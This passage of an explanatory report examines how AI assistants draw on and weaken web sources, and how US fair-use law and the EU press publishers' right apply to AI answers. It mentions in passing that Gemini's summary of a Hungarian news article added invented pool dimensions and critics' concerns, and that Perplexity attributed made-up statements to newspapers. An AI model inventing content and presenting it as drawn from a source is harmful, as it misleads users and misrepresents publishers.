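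These figures show what sites asked crawlers to do, but crawlers can ignore the requests. A site's terms also often contradicted its robots.txt file, for example by forbidding what the file allowed.

Reputable sources seem more likely than unreliable ones to block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites fully blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. If all of these sites blocked the same crawler, it could read only 40% of the reputable sites but about 91% of the misinformation sites. Developers can filter out unreliable sites, but this doesn't give them the reputable reporting they are missing.

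AI companies have lost less access to web pages for grounding answers than for training models. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 6.0% of websites blocked Perplexity's search crawler and 6.5% blocked ChatGPT-User, which opens pages on users' behalf. Since 4.0% blocked Google's ordinary search crawler, only 2–3% of websites seem to have singled out these AI tools. These averages cover all kinds of sites, so they probably understate how often news publishers block crawlers.

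Some publishers block all crawlers except those of a paying partner. The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Le Monde, for example, admitted OpenAI's crawlers and blocked others. Universities and small companies that depend on free web data then lose access to the whole newspaper, while OpenAI keeps it.

### When assistants retrieve machine-written pages

Assistants already cite many AI-generated pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four assistants 712 questions about politics, health and the environment and checked the pages the assistants cited. About 16% of the pages the researchers could read appeared to be AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The true figures may be higher, because the detector missed about 31% of test articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing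 AI-written news.

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) report a much higher figure for ChatGPT. In June 2026, a different detector classified 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited as at least partly AI-written. Most of their questions asked for comparisons, such as the best restaurants in a city, and companies have a strong incentive to publish pages that recommend themselves. On more general questions, such as how to improve a personal brand, the figure was 27.5%.

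Druck and Smith, of the company Graphite Growth, also simulated what might happen if assistants kept retrieving their own work. They asked a model a question ten times, giving it real web pages to answer from. They turned one of its answers into an article, replaced one of the web pages with the article, and asked again. For the question "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", some names appeared in all ten answers at first and others in only two. After five rounds, every answer named exactly the same people.

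Across 1,528 simulations with several models, 79.6% collapsed, meaning they ended with answers that were essentially identical. Collapse was also common in a more realistic version, where the model's articles joined a growing pool and competed with the original pages in a search. In its main run, answers to 74% of the comparison questions collapsed. One reason was that the models cited their own articles more often than other articles, even after the researchers adjusted for quality.

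The simulations are a worst case in one important way, because nobody published anything new while they ran. They also used questions without a single right answer, so they measured variety rather than accuracy. If every assistant recommended the same five restaurants, other restaurants would be worse off, but the recommendations might still be good.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, measured how AI-written articles affected the accuracy of answers based on search results. They took 1,000 questions with known answers, collected ten web pages for each, and gradually added 20 AI-written articles that combined information from those pages. By the end, the AI articles made up 67% of the pool and about 80% of the top ten search results. Answer accuracy hardly changed, starting at 68% and ending at 68% or 70%, depending on the search method.

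The AI articles were correct more often than the web pages they drew on, probably because each article combined several pages. But the experiment never removed the original pages, so it doesn't show how accurate the articles would be without new pages to combine.

Yu and colleagues also tested articles with deliberate errors. With a standard keyword search, these made up about 19% of the top ten results, and accuracy fell from 68% to 66%. A search that used a language model to rank the pages kept out almost all of the flawed articles. Assistants can therefore resist some false pages when good ones are available for comparison.

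Errors are harder to catch once other sites have copied them. Suppose the newspaper mistakenly prints May instead of March as the deadline for heirs to file their form, and a dozen websites use AI to rewrite the article. An assistant then finds 13 pages that give the deadline as May. All of them depend on one reporter's notes, though they look like independent confirmation. A second reporter at the meeting could have exposed the mistake. A correction in the newspaper could have too, if the assistant gave it more weight than the 12 copies.

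### What could replace human web pages

AI developers can filter web text, pay experts, license archives and generate their own data, so they no longer depend on whatever people post online. This is the strongest reason to doubt that weaker sources will hold AI back.

Developers can get most of the benefit of filtering by removing repetitive and inaccurate text, without identifying every machine-written page. Detecting machine-written text would still help, and Xie and Hu describe proposals to mark AI output with hidden watermarks so that developers can exclude it. But according to *SynthSentry* (2026), the studies of model collapse it reviews provide no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection of text is contaminated.

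Experts can write answers and correct a model's mistakes in subjects where web sources are weak. Fono and colleagues call such work prohibitively expensive, which is one reason free forum posts have been so valuable. Large companies can afford it in profitable fields, but are less likely to pay for expert answers about one town's property taxes.

Training on tasks with checkable answers can even produce knowledge that no human has written down. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to use the methods that succeeded. The checker can be software that verifies every step of a proof or a set of tests that code must pass. Models have advanced fast in mathematics and code this way.

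The argument from Stack Overflow's decline is weaker for assistants that can run code. A programmer once needed someone to post a warning that a solution had stopped working in version 3 of some software. Such an assistant can install version 3 and test the solution itself. It would still miss some of what people used to post, such as which of two working tools is less trouble after a year of use.

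### Facts that nobody has reported

These methods work much less well for facts that someone has to go out and observe. Reasoning about tax law can't show whether the council voted yes last night. Filtering only removes text, and an archive licensed last year ends before the vote. A model could generate a thousand plausible reports of the meeting, but a program couldn't identify the correct ones without a record of the real result. An AI company could get that record by employing its own reporter to attend the meeting.

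Official records are a better substitute. If the council publishes its minutes or streams its meetings, an assistant can read or transcribe them without any newspaper. That may be enough to report the result of the vote. But the record won't include the assessor's explanation of how the rule applies to inherited houses unless someone asked for it during the meeting. An AI agent could email the assessor, but it would have to know which question to ask and notice if the reply contradicted the ordinance. The assessor would also have to be willing to answer.

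A new drug's side effects present a similar problem. Suppose a drug causes liver damage in one patient in 10,000, and its makers test it on 3,000 people. The chance that none of them suffers it is about 74%. A model might predict the risk from the drug's chemistry, but no one can learn whether the prediction is right, or how often the damage occurs, until people take the drug. Doctors then have to report the cases, or patients have to describe them publicly.

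Private conversations with assistants could supply some of these facts. Shumailov and colleagues predict that data from real human interactions will become more valuable as machine-written text spreads. If thousands of people tell a chatbot that they felt ill after starting the same drug, the company that runs it could notice the pattern before any regulator does. But the chatbot can't examine these people, and many may have blamed the drug for an unrelated illness. Doctors and rival AI companies also can't use or check the information unless the company publishes what it finds.

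Fono and colleagues propose a more public arrangement, in which AI companies send forums the questions their models can't answer, so that people can discuss them openly. In simulations with real forum data, the questions most useful for improving a model were often not the ones that attracted the most readers. The arrangement also requires enough knowledgeable people to stay on the forums and answer.

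## When a summary counts as a substitute in United States copyright law

United States copyright law often won't help a newspaper that loses readers to AI answers, because it protects the way someone expresses information but lets anyone use the information itself. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court let a publisher copy names and numbers from a telephone company's directory, however much work the company had put into collecting them.

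In the town tax example, the newspaper owns its sentences and, to some extent, its selection and arrangement of the material. It doesn't own the fact that heirs pay nothing extra for the first year if they file a form by March, even though nobody would have known this if the reporter hadn't called the assessor. An assistant can state that fact in its own words and satisfy every reader who wanted it without infringing the newspaper's copyright.

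A copyright claim requires copied expression, and an AI company may copy an article's expression at two stages. The system usually copies the whole article before answering, when a crawler saves the page or a retrieval system loads its text into the prompt. The answer may then repeat the article's sentences or paraphrase them closely. A court may have to judge the internal copy even if the answer contains none of the article's wording.

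### The four fair use factors

A company that has copied expression can still defend itself by showing that the copying was fair use. The Copyright Act tells judges to consider four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copied work, with factual works getting less protection than fiction
- how much of the work the defendant copied, and how important that part was
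- the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value

Judges consider substitution under the fourth fair use factor. They look at the harm from the defendant's own copying and at the harm that would follow if everyone did the same. They may also count lost licence fees, if the copyright owner sells such licences or could reasonably be expected to.

Some lost sales don't count as harm under the fourth fair use factor, which concerns a work's effect on the market for the original. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court explained that a savage parody might destroy demand for a song, as a harsh review might. That harm doesn't count because people don't listen to the parody as a replacement for the song.

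Lawyers disagree about how much weight to give the fourth factor. The Supreme Court called it the "single most important" factor in 1985, but in *Campbell* it told judges to weigh all four together. The copyright scholar Sag (2025) says in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that treating the fourth factor as the most important is plainly wrong under the Court's recent decisions. In practice the factors overlap, since a use with the same purpose as the original is also more likely to replace it.

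### How judges have applied the fourth factor

| Case | What the defendant copied | What its users received | Fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harper & Row v. Nation* (1985) | 300 to 400 words of an unpublished memoir | A magazine article containing them | No |
| *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003) and *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007) | Whole photographs | Small, low-resolution thumbnails | Yes |
| *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013) | News stories | Headlines, opening lines and extracts | No |
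| *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) | Millions of whole books | A few short snippets per search | Yes |
| *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) | Television broadcasts, around the clock | Clips of up to ten minutes | No |
| *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023) | A photograph of the musician Prince | A magazine illustration based on it | No, on purpose alone |

*Harper & Row* concerned Gerald Ford's memoir. Time magazine had agreed to pay $25,000 to print extracts about his pardon of Richard Nixon, but The Nation obtained the manuscript and published its own article first. Time cancelled the deal and withheld half the fee. The Supreme Court decided that The Nation had taken the heart of the book and cost the publisher a sale, even though the copied words were a tiny part of the manuscript.

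Justice William Brennan argued in dissent that Time might have cancelled because The Nation had revealed the news in the memoir, which it was free to do, and not because it had quoted a few hundred words. The majority replied that once the publisher had shown a plausible link between the copying and its loss, The Nation had to prove that the loss would have happened anyway. When an AI answer mixes facts anyone may use with a few copied sentences, it is similarly hard to tell what caused the source's loss, because the facts may account for most of the lost visits.

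The thumbnail cases involved search engines that copied entire photographs. The appeals court for the western states found that the small versions helped people locate pictures and were too coarse to replace them. Perfect 10, which sold photographs of nude models, objected that it also sold small images for mobile phones. The court accepted that thumbnails could in theory replace these, but found no evidence that anyone had used Google's thumbnails that way.

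Google Books scanned more than 20 million books, but a search showed at most three snippets from a book, each about an eighth of a page long. Google permanently hid some passages so that nobody could piece a book together from repeated searches. It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or collections of short poems, where one snippet might be all a reader needed.

In Authors Guild v. Google, the plaintiffs argued that showing snippets of their books in search results would cost them some sales, and the court agreed. It gave the example of a student who needs to know the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, finds "1921" in a snippet and no longer needs the book. The court said this loss generally wouldn't count, because the student wanted a historical fact, which Google could have taken from the book and told him directly. AI assistants now answer questions this way, and it is hard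 to find a passage in American case law that helps them more.

Meltwater's news-monitoring service gave subscribers extracts from Associated Press (AP) stories, along with links to the stories. The extracts made up between 4.5% and 61% of each story in the lawsuit. Meltwater called itself a search engine, but its subscribers opened well under 1% of the stories. The judge concluded that subscribers used the extracts in place of the stories and that AP was losing licence fees of the kind Meltwater's competitors paid.

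TVEyes let subscribers search what broadcasters said and watch the clips. Fox News objected to the clips but not the search index. The appeals court in New York, which had also decided the Google Books case, found the service somewhat transformative. But news segments are short, so a ten-minute clip often contained everything a viewer wanted. TVEyes also charged $500 a month, which suggested that Fox could have sold the same access itself.

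Lynn Goldsmith, the photographer in *Warhol*, licensed her portrait of Prince to Vanity Fair in 1984 as a reference for an Andy Warhol illustration. Warhol made further versions, and in 2016 his foundation licensed one to Condé Nast for $10,000 without paying Goldsmith. The Supreme Court considered only the purpose of the 2016 licence. It held that both pictures were used to illustrate magazine stories about Prince, so Warhol's distinctive style could not justify the use by itself. An AI company faces a similar problem if it argues that a summary in new words is transformative, because the article and the summary may have the same purpose of telling people what happened.

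### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, issued the first American appellate ruling on copying to train AI. The case involved Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. Ross Intelligence, a startup that closed in 2021, used headnotes to build a rival service.

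Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, describes how the copying worked. Ross wanted a tool that would take a plain-language question and return relevant passages from about ten million court opinions, which nobody owns. It hired a company to write about 25,000 training memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages that the writers graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. To save time, the writers turned thousands of headnotes into questions. For instance, a headnote saying that a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days could become a question about whether a landlord must do so. The "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

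Ross's tool generated no text of its own and never displayed a headnote. But Ross advertised it as an alternative to Westlaw at a similar price, and some law firms switched.

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, originally left fair use to a jury. He thought Ross might have created a new kind of research platform that didn't replace Westlaw (Sookman, 2025, *AI training copyright infringement and fair use Thomson Reuters v Ross*). In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use. The Third Circuit agreed.

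Much of the court's reasoning concerned purpose. Ross argued that it had used the headnotes only in training, whereas Westlaw displayed them to lawyers. The court accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, but Ross was training a product to help people find law, and Westlaw used the headnotes for the same purpose. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the court called Ross's use "minimally transformative at best".

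*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the court weighed the remaining factors. The headnotes were published and mostly factual, which slightly favoured Ross. Ross had copied less than a tenth of one percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court treated each headnote as a complete work. It also found that Ross had needed none of them, since it could have written its questions from the free opinions. The fourth factor favoured Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. The court distinguished Google Books, which could lead a reader to buy a book, from a tool meant to replace Westlaw.

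The Third Circuit ruled against Ross even though Ross's output contained no protected expression. The ruling complicates the common assumption that internal copying is fair use when an AI's answers don't substantially reproduce protected expression. Seven months earlier, Diab (2026) had noted in *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* that American courts had consistently allowed such copying as fair use.

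An assistant that retrieves a news article has an argument that Ross lacked. In older software cases, courts allowed companies to copy whole programs because the companies could find no other way to reach the unprotected parts. The Third Circuit distinguished those cases because Ross had copied headnotes for convenience. If the assessor's comments about inherited houses appear only in the newspaper, an assistant has to read the article to learn them. But the lack of another source also makes the answer a closer substitute for the article, and no appeals court has yet said how to weigh these points for a news answer.

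### Reactions to the Ross ruling

Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for writers who want their work to reach a wide audience, had supported Ross. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), it argues that the court got the merger doctrine wrong and did a disservice to fair use. Under that doctrine, courts refuse to protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, because protecting the words would also give their owner control of the idea. A one-sentence statement of a legal rule is a natural candidate for the doctrine.

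The court thought the headnotes qualified for copyright protection because Westlaw's editors had made enough choices about which point to cover, which facts to include and how to phrase them. The way Bibas selected the 2,243 headnotes gives this view some support. He chose them because the memo questions followed the headnotes closely but differed a lot from the opinions, so each point could be stated in at least two ways, though not necessarily in many. The court left open whether a headnote copied word for word from an opinion would be protected.

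The organisation's wider worry is that the trial court's reasoning could inhibit researchers who copy material to extract and report facts, as it warned in a 2025 brief quoted in IPWatchdog's *Amici Back AI Company's Third Circuit Appeal of Summary Judgment* (2025). The appeals court's emphasis on competition makes this less likely for a historian or a medical researcher, who isn't trying to replace the works she copies. An AI company that copies news to answer questions about it has more reason to worry.

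The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, draws the opposite lesson. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) reads the court's fair use analysis as a warning to companies whose models write text. If other courts also judge training by the resulting product, those companies can't rely on the technical difference between reading an article and learning from it.

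The ruling may still have limited reach. The court stressed that this wasn't a case about generative AI, though lawyers expect litigants in other AI lawsuits to test its reasoning soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross trained a tool for one purpose, whereas a general chatbot can write code, translate letters and do many other things that don't compete with a particular newspaper. The ruling also doesn't bind courts in New York and California, where publishers and authors have filed most of the large AI lawsuits. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that in November 2026 Ross asked all the judges of the Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had "asked the wrong question" at every turn.

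### The building codes case

On 7 April 2026, less than six months before it ruled against Ross, the Third Circuit sided with UpCodes, a company that had copied far more than Ross had. UpCodes runs a searchable website of building codes, many of which incorporate technical standards that the organisation ASTM develops and sells. UpCodes published the standards in full, and ASTM asked for an order to take them down while its lawsuit continued. The court refused because it thought UpCodes would probably win on fair use.

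LawSites' *Third Circuit rules that UpCodes publication of incorporated building standards is likely* (2026) explains that the court saw UpCodes' purpose as different from ASTM's. ASTM wrote the standards as technical guidance, while UpCodes published them after governments had adopted them, to tell people what the law required. The court considered copying whole standards reasonable for that purpose and found that even the explanatory notes helped readers comply.

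| | UpCodes | Ross |
|---|---|---|
| Amount copied | Entire standards | A tiny share of Westlaw's headnotes |
| Shown to users | All of it | None of it |
| Purpose, according to the court | To tell people what the law is | To help people find law, like Westlaw |
| Evidence of a lost market | Unclear | Ross aimed to replace Westlaw, and some firms switched |
| Result | Probably fair use | Not fair use |

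The fourth factor was inconclusive in the UpCodes case because the court didn't know how much of ASTM's revenue came from standards that had become law, according to the summary in the U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). The court saw a clear public benefit in free access to the law, but it also recognised that the public could suffer if heavy losses discouraged ASTM from updating its standards. Publishers raise the same worry about AI answers weakening the sources behind them.

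Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* objects that the harm was obvious, since ASTM depends on licensing the documents that UpCodes gives away. The objection is serious because a builder who can read a standard for free has little reason to buy it. But some buyers may want standards that no law has adopted, and ASTM had the burden of showing that it was likely to win before trial. *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, published by the law firm Sterne Kessler before the Ross ruling, similarly notes that the UpCodes decision depended on ASTM's failure to prove that UpCodes had taken over its market, and that Thomson Reuters had stronger evidence.

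The decision mostly helps AI answers that use official material. An assistant that quotes the town's tax ordinance in full is telling people what the law is, and the ordinance isn't under copyright. The newspaper's explanation of the ordinance is closer to a Westlaw headnote.

### Market dilution

Ross built one product to compete with another. A model that writes text can also harm a market by producing thousands of new works that copy nothing from any particular book but compete with all of them. Lawyers call this market dilution. Two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about it in decisions issued two days apart in June 2025.

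In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, but he didn't excuse Anthropic for keeping a library of pirated books. The authors had argued that Claude would produce a flood of competing works. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books, and he concluded that copyright doesn't protect authors from that sort of competition.

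In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria called Alsup's comparison inapt because a teacher helps children who may each write a book one day, while a model lets a single user produce enormous numbers of works very quickly. He thought readers would still want Robert Caro's books on Lyndon Johnson, but that machine-written biographies might take readers from lesser-known ones, and fewer people would then write them. In his view, this kind of market dilution would often defeat a fair use defence. Meta won anyway, because the 13 authors suing it had presented no meaningful evidence that its models were diluting the market for their books.

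The statute's wording supports Chhabria's view. Congress told judges to consider the effect of "the use" on the market and didn't say that the harm must come from an infringing work. The Copyright Office took a similar position in its May 2025 report, though it acknowledged that this was uncharted territory. Alsup's approach fits better with earlier cases about substitution. If a new biography of Johnson copies nobody's expression, its author is normally free to draw every reader away from older biographies, and it isn't clear why that should change because a machine learned to write by reading them.

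Both judges, however, refused to count as harm the fees that authors could have charged for training licences. If such fees always counted, a copyright owner could show harm from any unlicensed use merely by saying that she would have charged for it. Sag notes that Bibas had taken the opposite view in the Ross case, where he wrote that the effect on a potential market for AI training data was enough. As publishers and AI companies sign more licensing deals, judges may find that market harder to dismiss.

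The disagreement over dilution is unresolved. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, and the Third Circuit's case did not involve a flood of machine-written works, because Ross's tool did not generate text. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, also points out that Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI compete with the people suing them.

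If courts accepted dilution, evidence of lost visits would help newspapers more. But Agarwal and Sen's experiment wouldn't be enough by itself, because it measured the effect of AI Overviews on all websites together. A newspaper would probably need to show that the copying of its own articles caused some of its losses, and an AI company would reply that its assistant could have given the same answer from another outlet's report.

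### Lawsuits over AI answers

Publishers have sued several companies over AI-generated answers. Before fair use becomes an issue, a publisher has to show that an answer is "substantially similar" to the expression in its article. Judges have reached different results, depending mostly on how closely the answers followed the original wording and whether the original was fact or fiction.

In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York dismissed a claim that summaries by ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot infringed articles by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom. According to Diab, Stein read about a dozen pages of summaries and found that they differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. They also arranged the facts differently, often as bullet points. Two of the summaries contained long word-for-word extracts, so the decision doesn't mean that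 the newsroom would have lost a separate challenge to those extracts.

Six months later, Stein let novelists including George R.R. Martin continue with a claim over ChatGPT's summaries of their books. He found that the summaries included protected elements of Martin's work, such as setting, plot and characters. Retelling a novel's plot takes some of its expression because the novelist invented the events, unlike a reporter, who discovers them. Sag thinks Stein went too far even for fiction, because the same reasoning would make Wikipedia's plot summaries infringing.

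In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss a copyright case that fourteen publishers, including The Guardian, The Atlantic and Condé Nast, had brought against Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses. She also confirmed that Cohere could republish the facts in the publishers' articles. Tobitt (2025), in *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere*, reports that the publishers gave the court 75 examples. They said that 50 included word-for-word copies and that the other 25 mixed copying with close paraphrase. In response to one question about undecided voters, Cohere's model allegedly reproduced eight of the ten paragraphs of a New Yorker article with very minor changes.

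McMahon had to assume the publishers' allegations were true, and she didn't decide whether the answers were fair use. The 75 examples were chosen, so they don't show how often ordinary customers receive answers like these. Even so, Diab expects a few substantial copies would be enough to send a similar case to trial.

The claims against Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, concern substitution more directly. Dow Jones and the New York Post sued it in 2024, and The New York Times followed in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026) describes the Times's complaint that Perplexity told people to "skip the links". Perplexity dropped the slogan after Dow Jones sued. The slogan resembles the evidence of Ross's plan to replace Westlaw, and a court could treat it as evidence that Perplexity saw its answers as replacements for articles.

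The Times also cites a study by TollBit, which found that AI search engines send about 96% less referral traffic to news sites and blogs. TollBit runs a platform for licensing content to AI companies, so it has an interest in the result. The drop in traffic is also weak evidence of copyright infringement by itself, since a search engine that gave only bare facts would send few visits too.

Perplexity replies that nobody can own facts or ideas, that it directs users to the original articles, and that the law has long let search companies index the web. The Times and Dow Jones have also brought trademark claims over invented statements that Perplexity attributed to them. A newspaper might win these claims even if it lost on copyright, because they don't depend on copied expression or lost visits.

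By February 2026, no court had decided whether an AI summary that resembles its source can be fair use. Diab argues that it can, because an assistant does much more than shorten articles. It also compares sources, answers follow-up questions and explains difficult ideas. He likens the assistant to the home video recorder, which the Supreme Court protected in 1984 because people could use it in many lawful ways. One weakness of this comparison is that the manufacturer sold recorders and its customers made the copies, whereas Perplexity fetches the articles and writes the answers itself.

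Diab also accepts that his argument depends on what users do. Frequent stopping after a first answer that closely resembles the article would weigh heavily against fair use. Agarwal and Sen's experiment, in which AI Overviews led to more zero-click searches, gives some reason to think many users do stop. But Agarwal and Sen didn't record how closely each Overview followed its sources. Lost visits would support a copyright claim only to the extent that people stopped because they had read the publisher's expression.

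Diab notes two lawsuits in which publishers use antitrust law to challenge Google's AI Overviews. They argue that Google effectively forces them to supply material for Overviews if they want to appear in search. An antitrust claim can succeed even if the Overviews contain only facts.

### The hot news claim

A newspaper that loses readers because others repeat the bare facts it reported can try one older legal theory. During the First World War, British and French censors barred the International News Service (INS) from sending cables home. INS copied the Associated Press's (AP's) war reports from early newspaper editions and public bulletin boards on the East Coast, rewrote some of them and sent them to its own newspapers further west. Because of the time difference, those newspapers could sometimes print the news as early as AP's members did.

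In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the Supreme Court accepted that nobody owned the news. It still stopped INS from selling AP's news while it was fresh, because INS was a direct competitor trying to "reap where it has not sown". Lawyers call the resulting claim hot news misappropriation. The decision no longer binds federal courts, but a few states, including New York, still recognize a version of the claim.

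The modern claim is very narrow, because the Copyright Act overrides most state laws that give similar protection. In *NBA v. Motorola* (1997), the appeals court in New York said that a claim could survive if:

- the publisher gathers information at a cost
- the information is time-sensitive
- the defendant free-rides on the publisher's work
- the two compete directly
- free-riding would reduce the incentive to gather the information so much that it threatened the existence or quality of the publisher's service

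An AI answer about last night's council vote could easily meet the first two conditions. To establish the last one, a newspaper would have to prove much of the chain of events from lost visits to weaker reporting, and the evidence for that chain is still thin.

Free-riding can also be hard to prove. In *Barclays v. Theflyonthewall.com* (2011), the same court allowed a financial news site to report banks' stock recommendations before the banks wanted the public to have them. The site had gathered the news itself and credited each bank, whereas INS had presented AP's reports as its own. Like the site, an assistant that names the newspaper credits its source, but it doesn't employ anyone to find the news. In April 2025, Stein dismissed a related misappropriation claim by The New York Times against OpenAI because the Copyright Act overrode it. American law also has no equivalent of the separate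 right for press publishers at issue in the European case *Like Company*.

### One investigation and three answers

Suppose the newspaper from the tax example spends three months examining council records and publishes a 900-word investigation. The article opens with a widow who struggled to pay the new tax on her empty cottage. It reveals that the town never billed 41 of the 60 empty houses on its list, that one developer owns 33 of the 41, and that the mayor blames a software error. A user asks an assistant what the newspaper found.

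| Answer | What it takes | Is the answer likely to infringe? |
|---|---|---|
| One line saying that the town failed to bill 41 of 60 empty houses | A fact | No |
| A 90-word paragraph in new words | The main facts | Probably not |
| A 90-word paragraph built from the reporter's own sentences | The main facts and the best wording | Quite possibly |
| A 600-word retelling, section by section | The facts, the structure and close paraphrases of most passages | Probably |

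The one-line answer copies no expression. A user who wanted only the number has no reason to open the article, like the student who wanted the year of Roosevelt's illness, and the newspaper can't count losing her as a reader as harm under the fourth factor. The newspaper could still challenge the internal copy the assistant made to find the number. It would cite Ross, and the AI company would answer that it had to read the article to reach a fact that appeared nowhere else. The newspaper could also bring a hot news claim in the first few days, but it would probably struggle to show that such answers threatened its existence or the quality of its reporting.

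Whether the paragraph infringes depends on its wording. If it gives the finding, the developer's share and the mayor's explanation in new sentences, it resembles the summaries that Stein found too different from the original articles to infringe. If it copies the reporter's best sentences, those 90 words are 10% of the article, which is within the range that Meltwater took from AP's stories. *Harper & Row* would also count against the AI company, because a short extract can contain the most valuable part of a work. Limiting how much an assistant quotes would reduce this risk without making the paragraph less informative.

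The retelling is the easiest for the newspaper to challenge, even if no full sentence matches. It opens with the widow, as the article does, presents the findings in the same order and closely paraphrases each passage. Some of this is free to use, since nobody owns the order in which events happened and the newspaper doesn't own the mayor's words. But the reporter chose to begin with the widow and to hold back the developer's name until halfway through, and an answer that repeats many such choices takes expression as well as facts. A fair use defence would then be weak, because the retelling has the same purpose as the article, covers nearly all of it and gives readers little reason to open it. Adding a link would not solve the problem, because Meltwater also supplied links and its subscribers rarely used them.

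## When a chatbot answer infringes press publishers' rights in the European Union

A newspaper in the European Union can challenge an AI answer without owning the copyright in the article behind it. Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive gives press publishers a separate right over online uses of their publications. In *Like Company v Google*, its first case about generative AI, the EU's Court of Justice has to decide how this right applies to a chatbot. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), dated 3 November, Maciej Szpunar advised the court to apply a test that depends partly on whether someone who reads the chatbot's answer still needs the article.

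### What Article 15 covers

Article 15 lets press publishers based in an EU country decide whether online services may copy their publications or make them available to the public. The IPKat's *CJEU receives first referral on chatbots and copyright* (2025) calls this a related right, which exists alongside copyright and often belongs to whoever invested in a work, such as a record company. The publisher doesn't have to show that each journalist transferred her copyright to it. The right expires two years after the end of the year in which the article appeared.

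The directive defines a press publication narrowly. The publication must consist mainly of journalism, belong to a regularly updated title such as a newspaper or magazine, inform the general public, and be under a publisher's editorial control. A news website can qualify without a print edition. Scientific journals don't qualify. A Reddit thread or a Wikipedia article probably doesn't either, because no publisher controls what the contributors write. Article 15 therefore gives little protection to many of the forums and reference sites that assistants use.

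Anyone may link to an article without permission, and online services may likewise use individual words or "very short extracts". The directive sets no word limit for these extracts, but under its preamble the exclusion should not be read so broadly that the right loses its effect. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a paper that Google funded, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue that paraphrases within the limits of a very short extract are also outside the right. That is plausible for a one-sentence answer, but many chatbot answers are much longer.

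Facts are also free to use. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar believes Article 15 protects only an article's particular form of expression. It exists to protect the investment in a publication and doesn't give publishers a monopoly on the news itself.

Unlike Spain's 2014 law on news extracts, Article 15 lets a publisher refuse a use, charge for it or allow it for free. Szpunar defended this freedom in another opinion, on 19 November 2026, about a Belgian law that sets up negotiations between publishers and online services. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he would let a national authority supervise these negotiations, but both sides must remain free not to sign a contract.

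### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

Like Company runs several Hungarian websites, including balatonkornyeke.hu, which publishes free articles about Lake Balaton and earns money from advertisements. In July 2023 it reported that the singer Kozsó had dreamed for more than 20 years of bringing freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake.

Someone later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Gemini described a special pool, 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. Gemini also wrote that critics feared for the dolphins and the environment. None of this was in the article. The figures are also inconsistent, since a rectangular pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

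Like Company sued Google in a regional court in Budapest. It claimed that Gemini, initially called Bard, had infringed its Article 15 right between June 2023 and May 2024. The company made no copyright claim. In March 2025, the Budapest court paused the case and sent the Court of Justice four questions, two about training Gemini and two about its answers.

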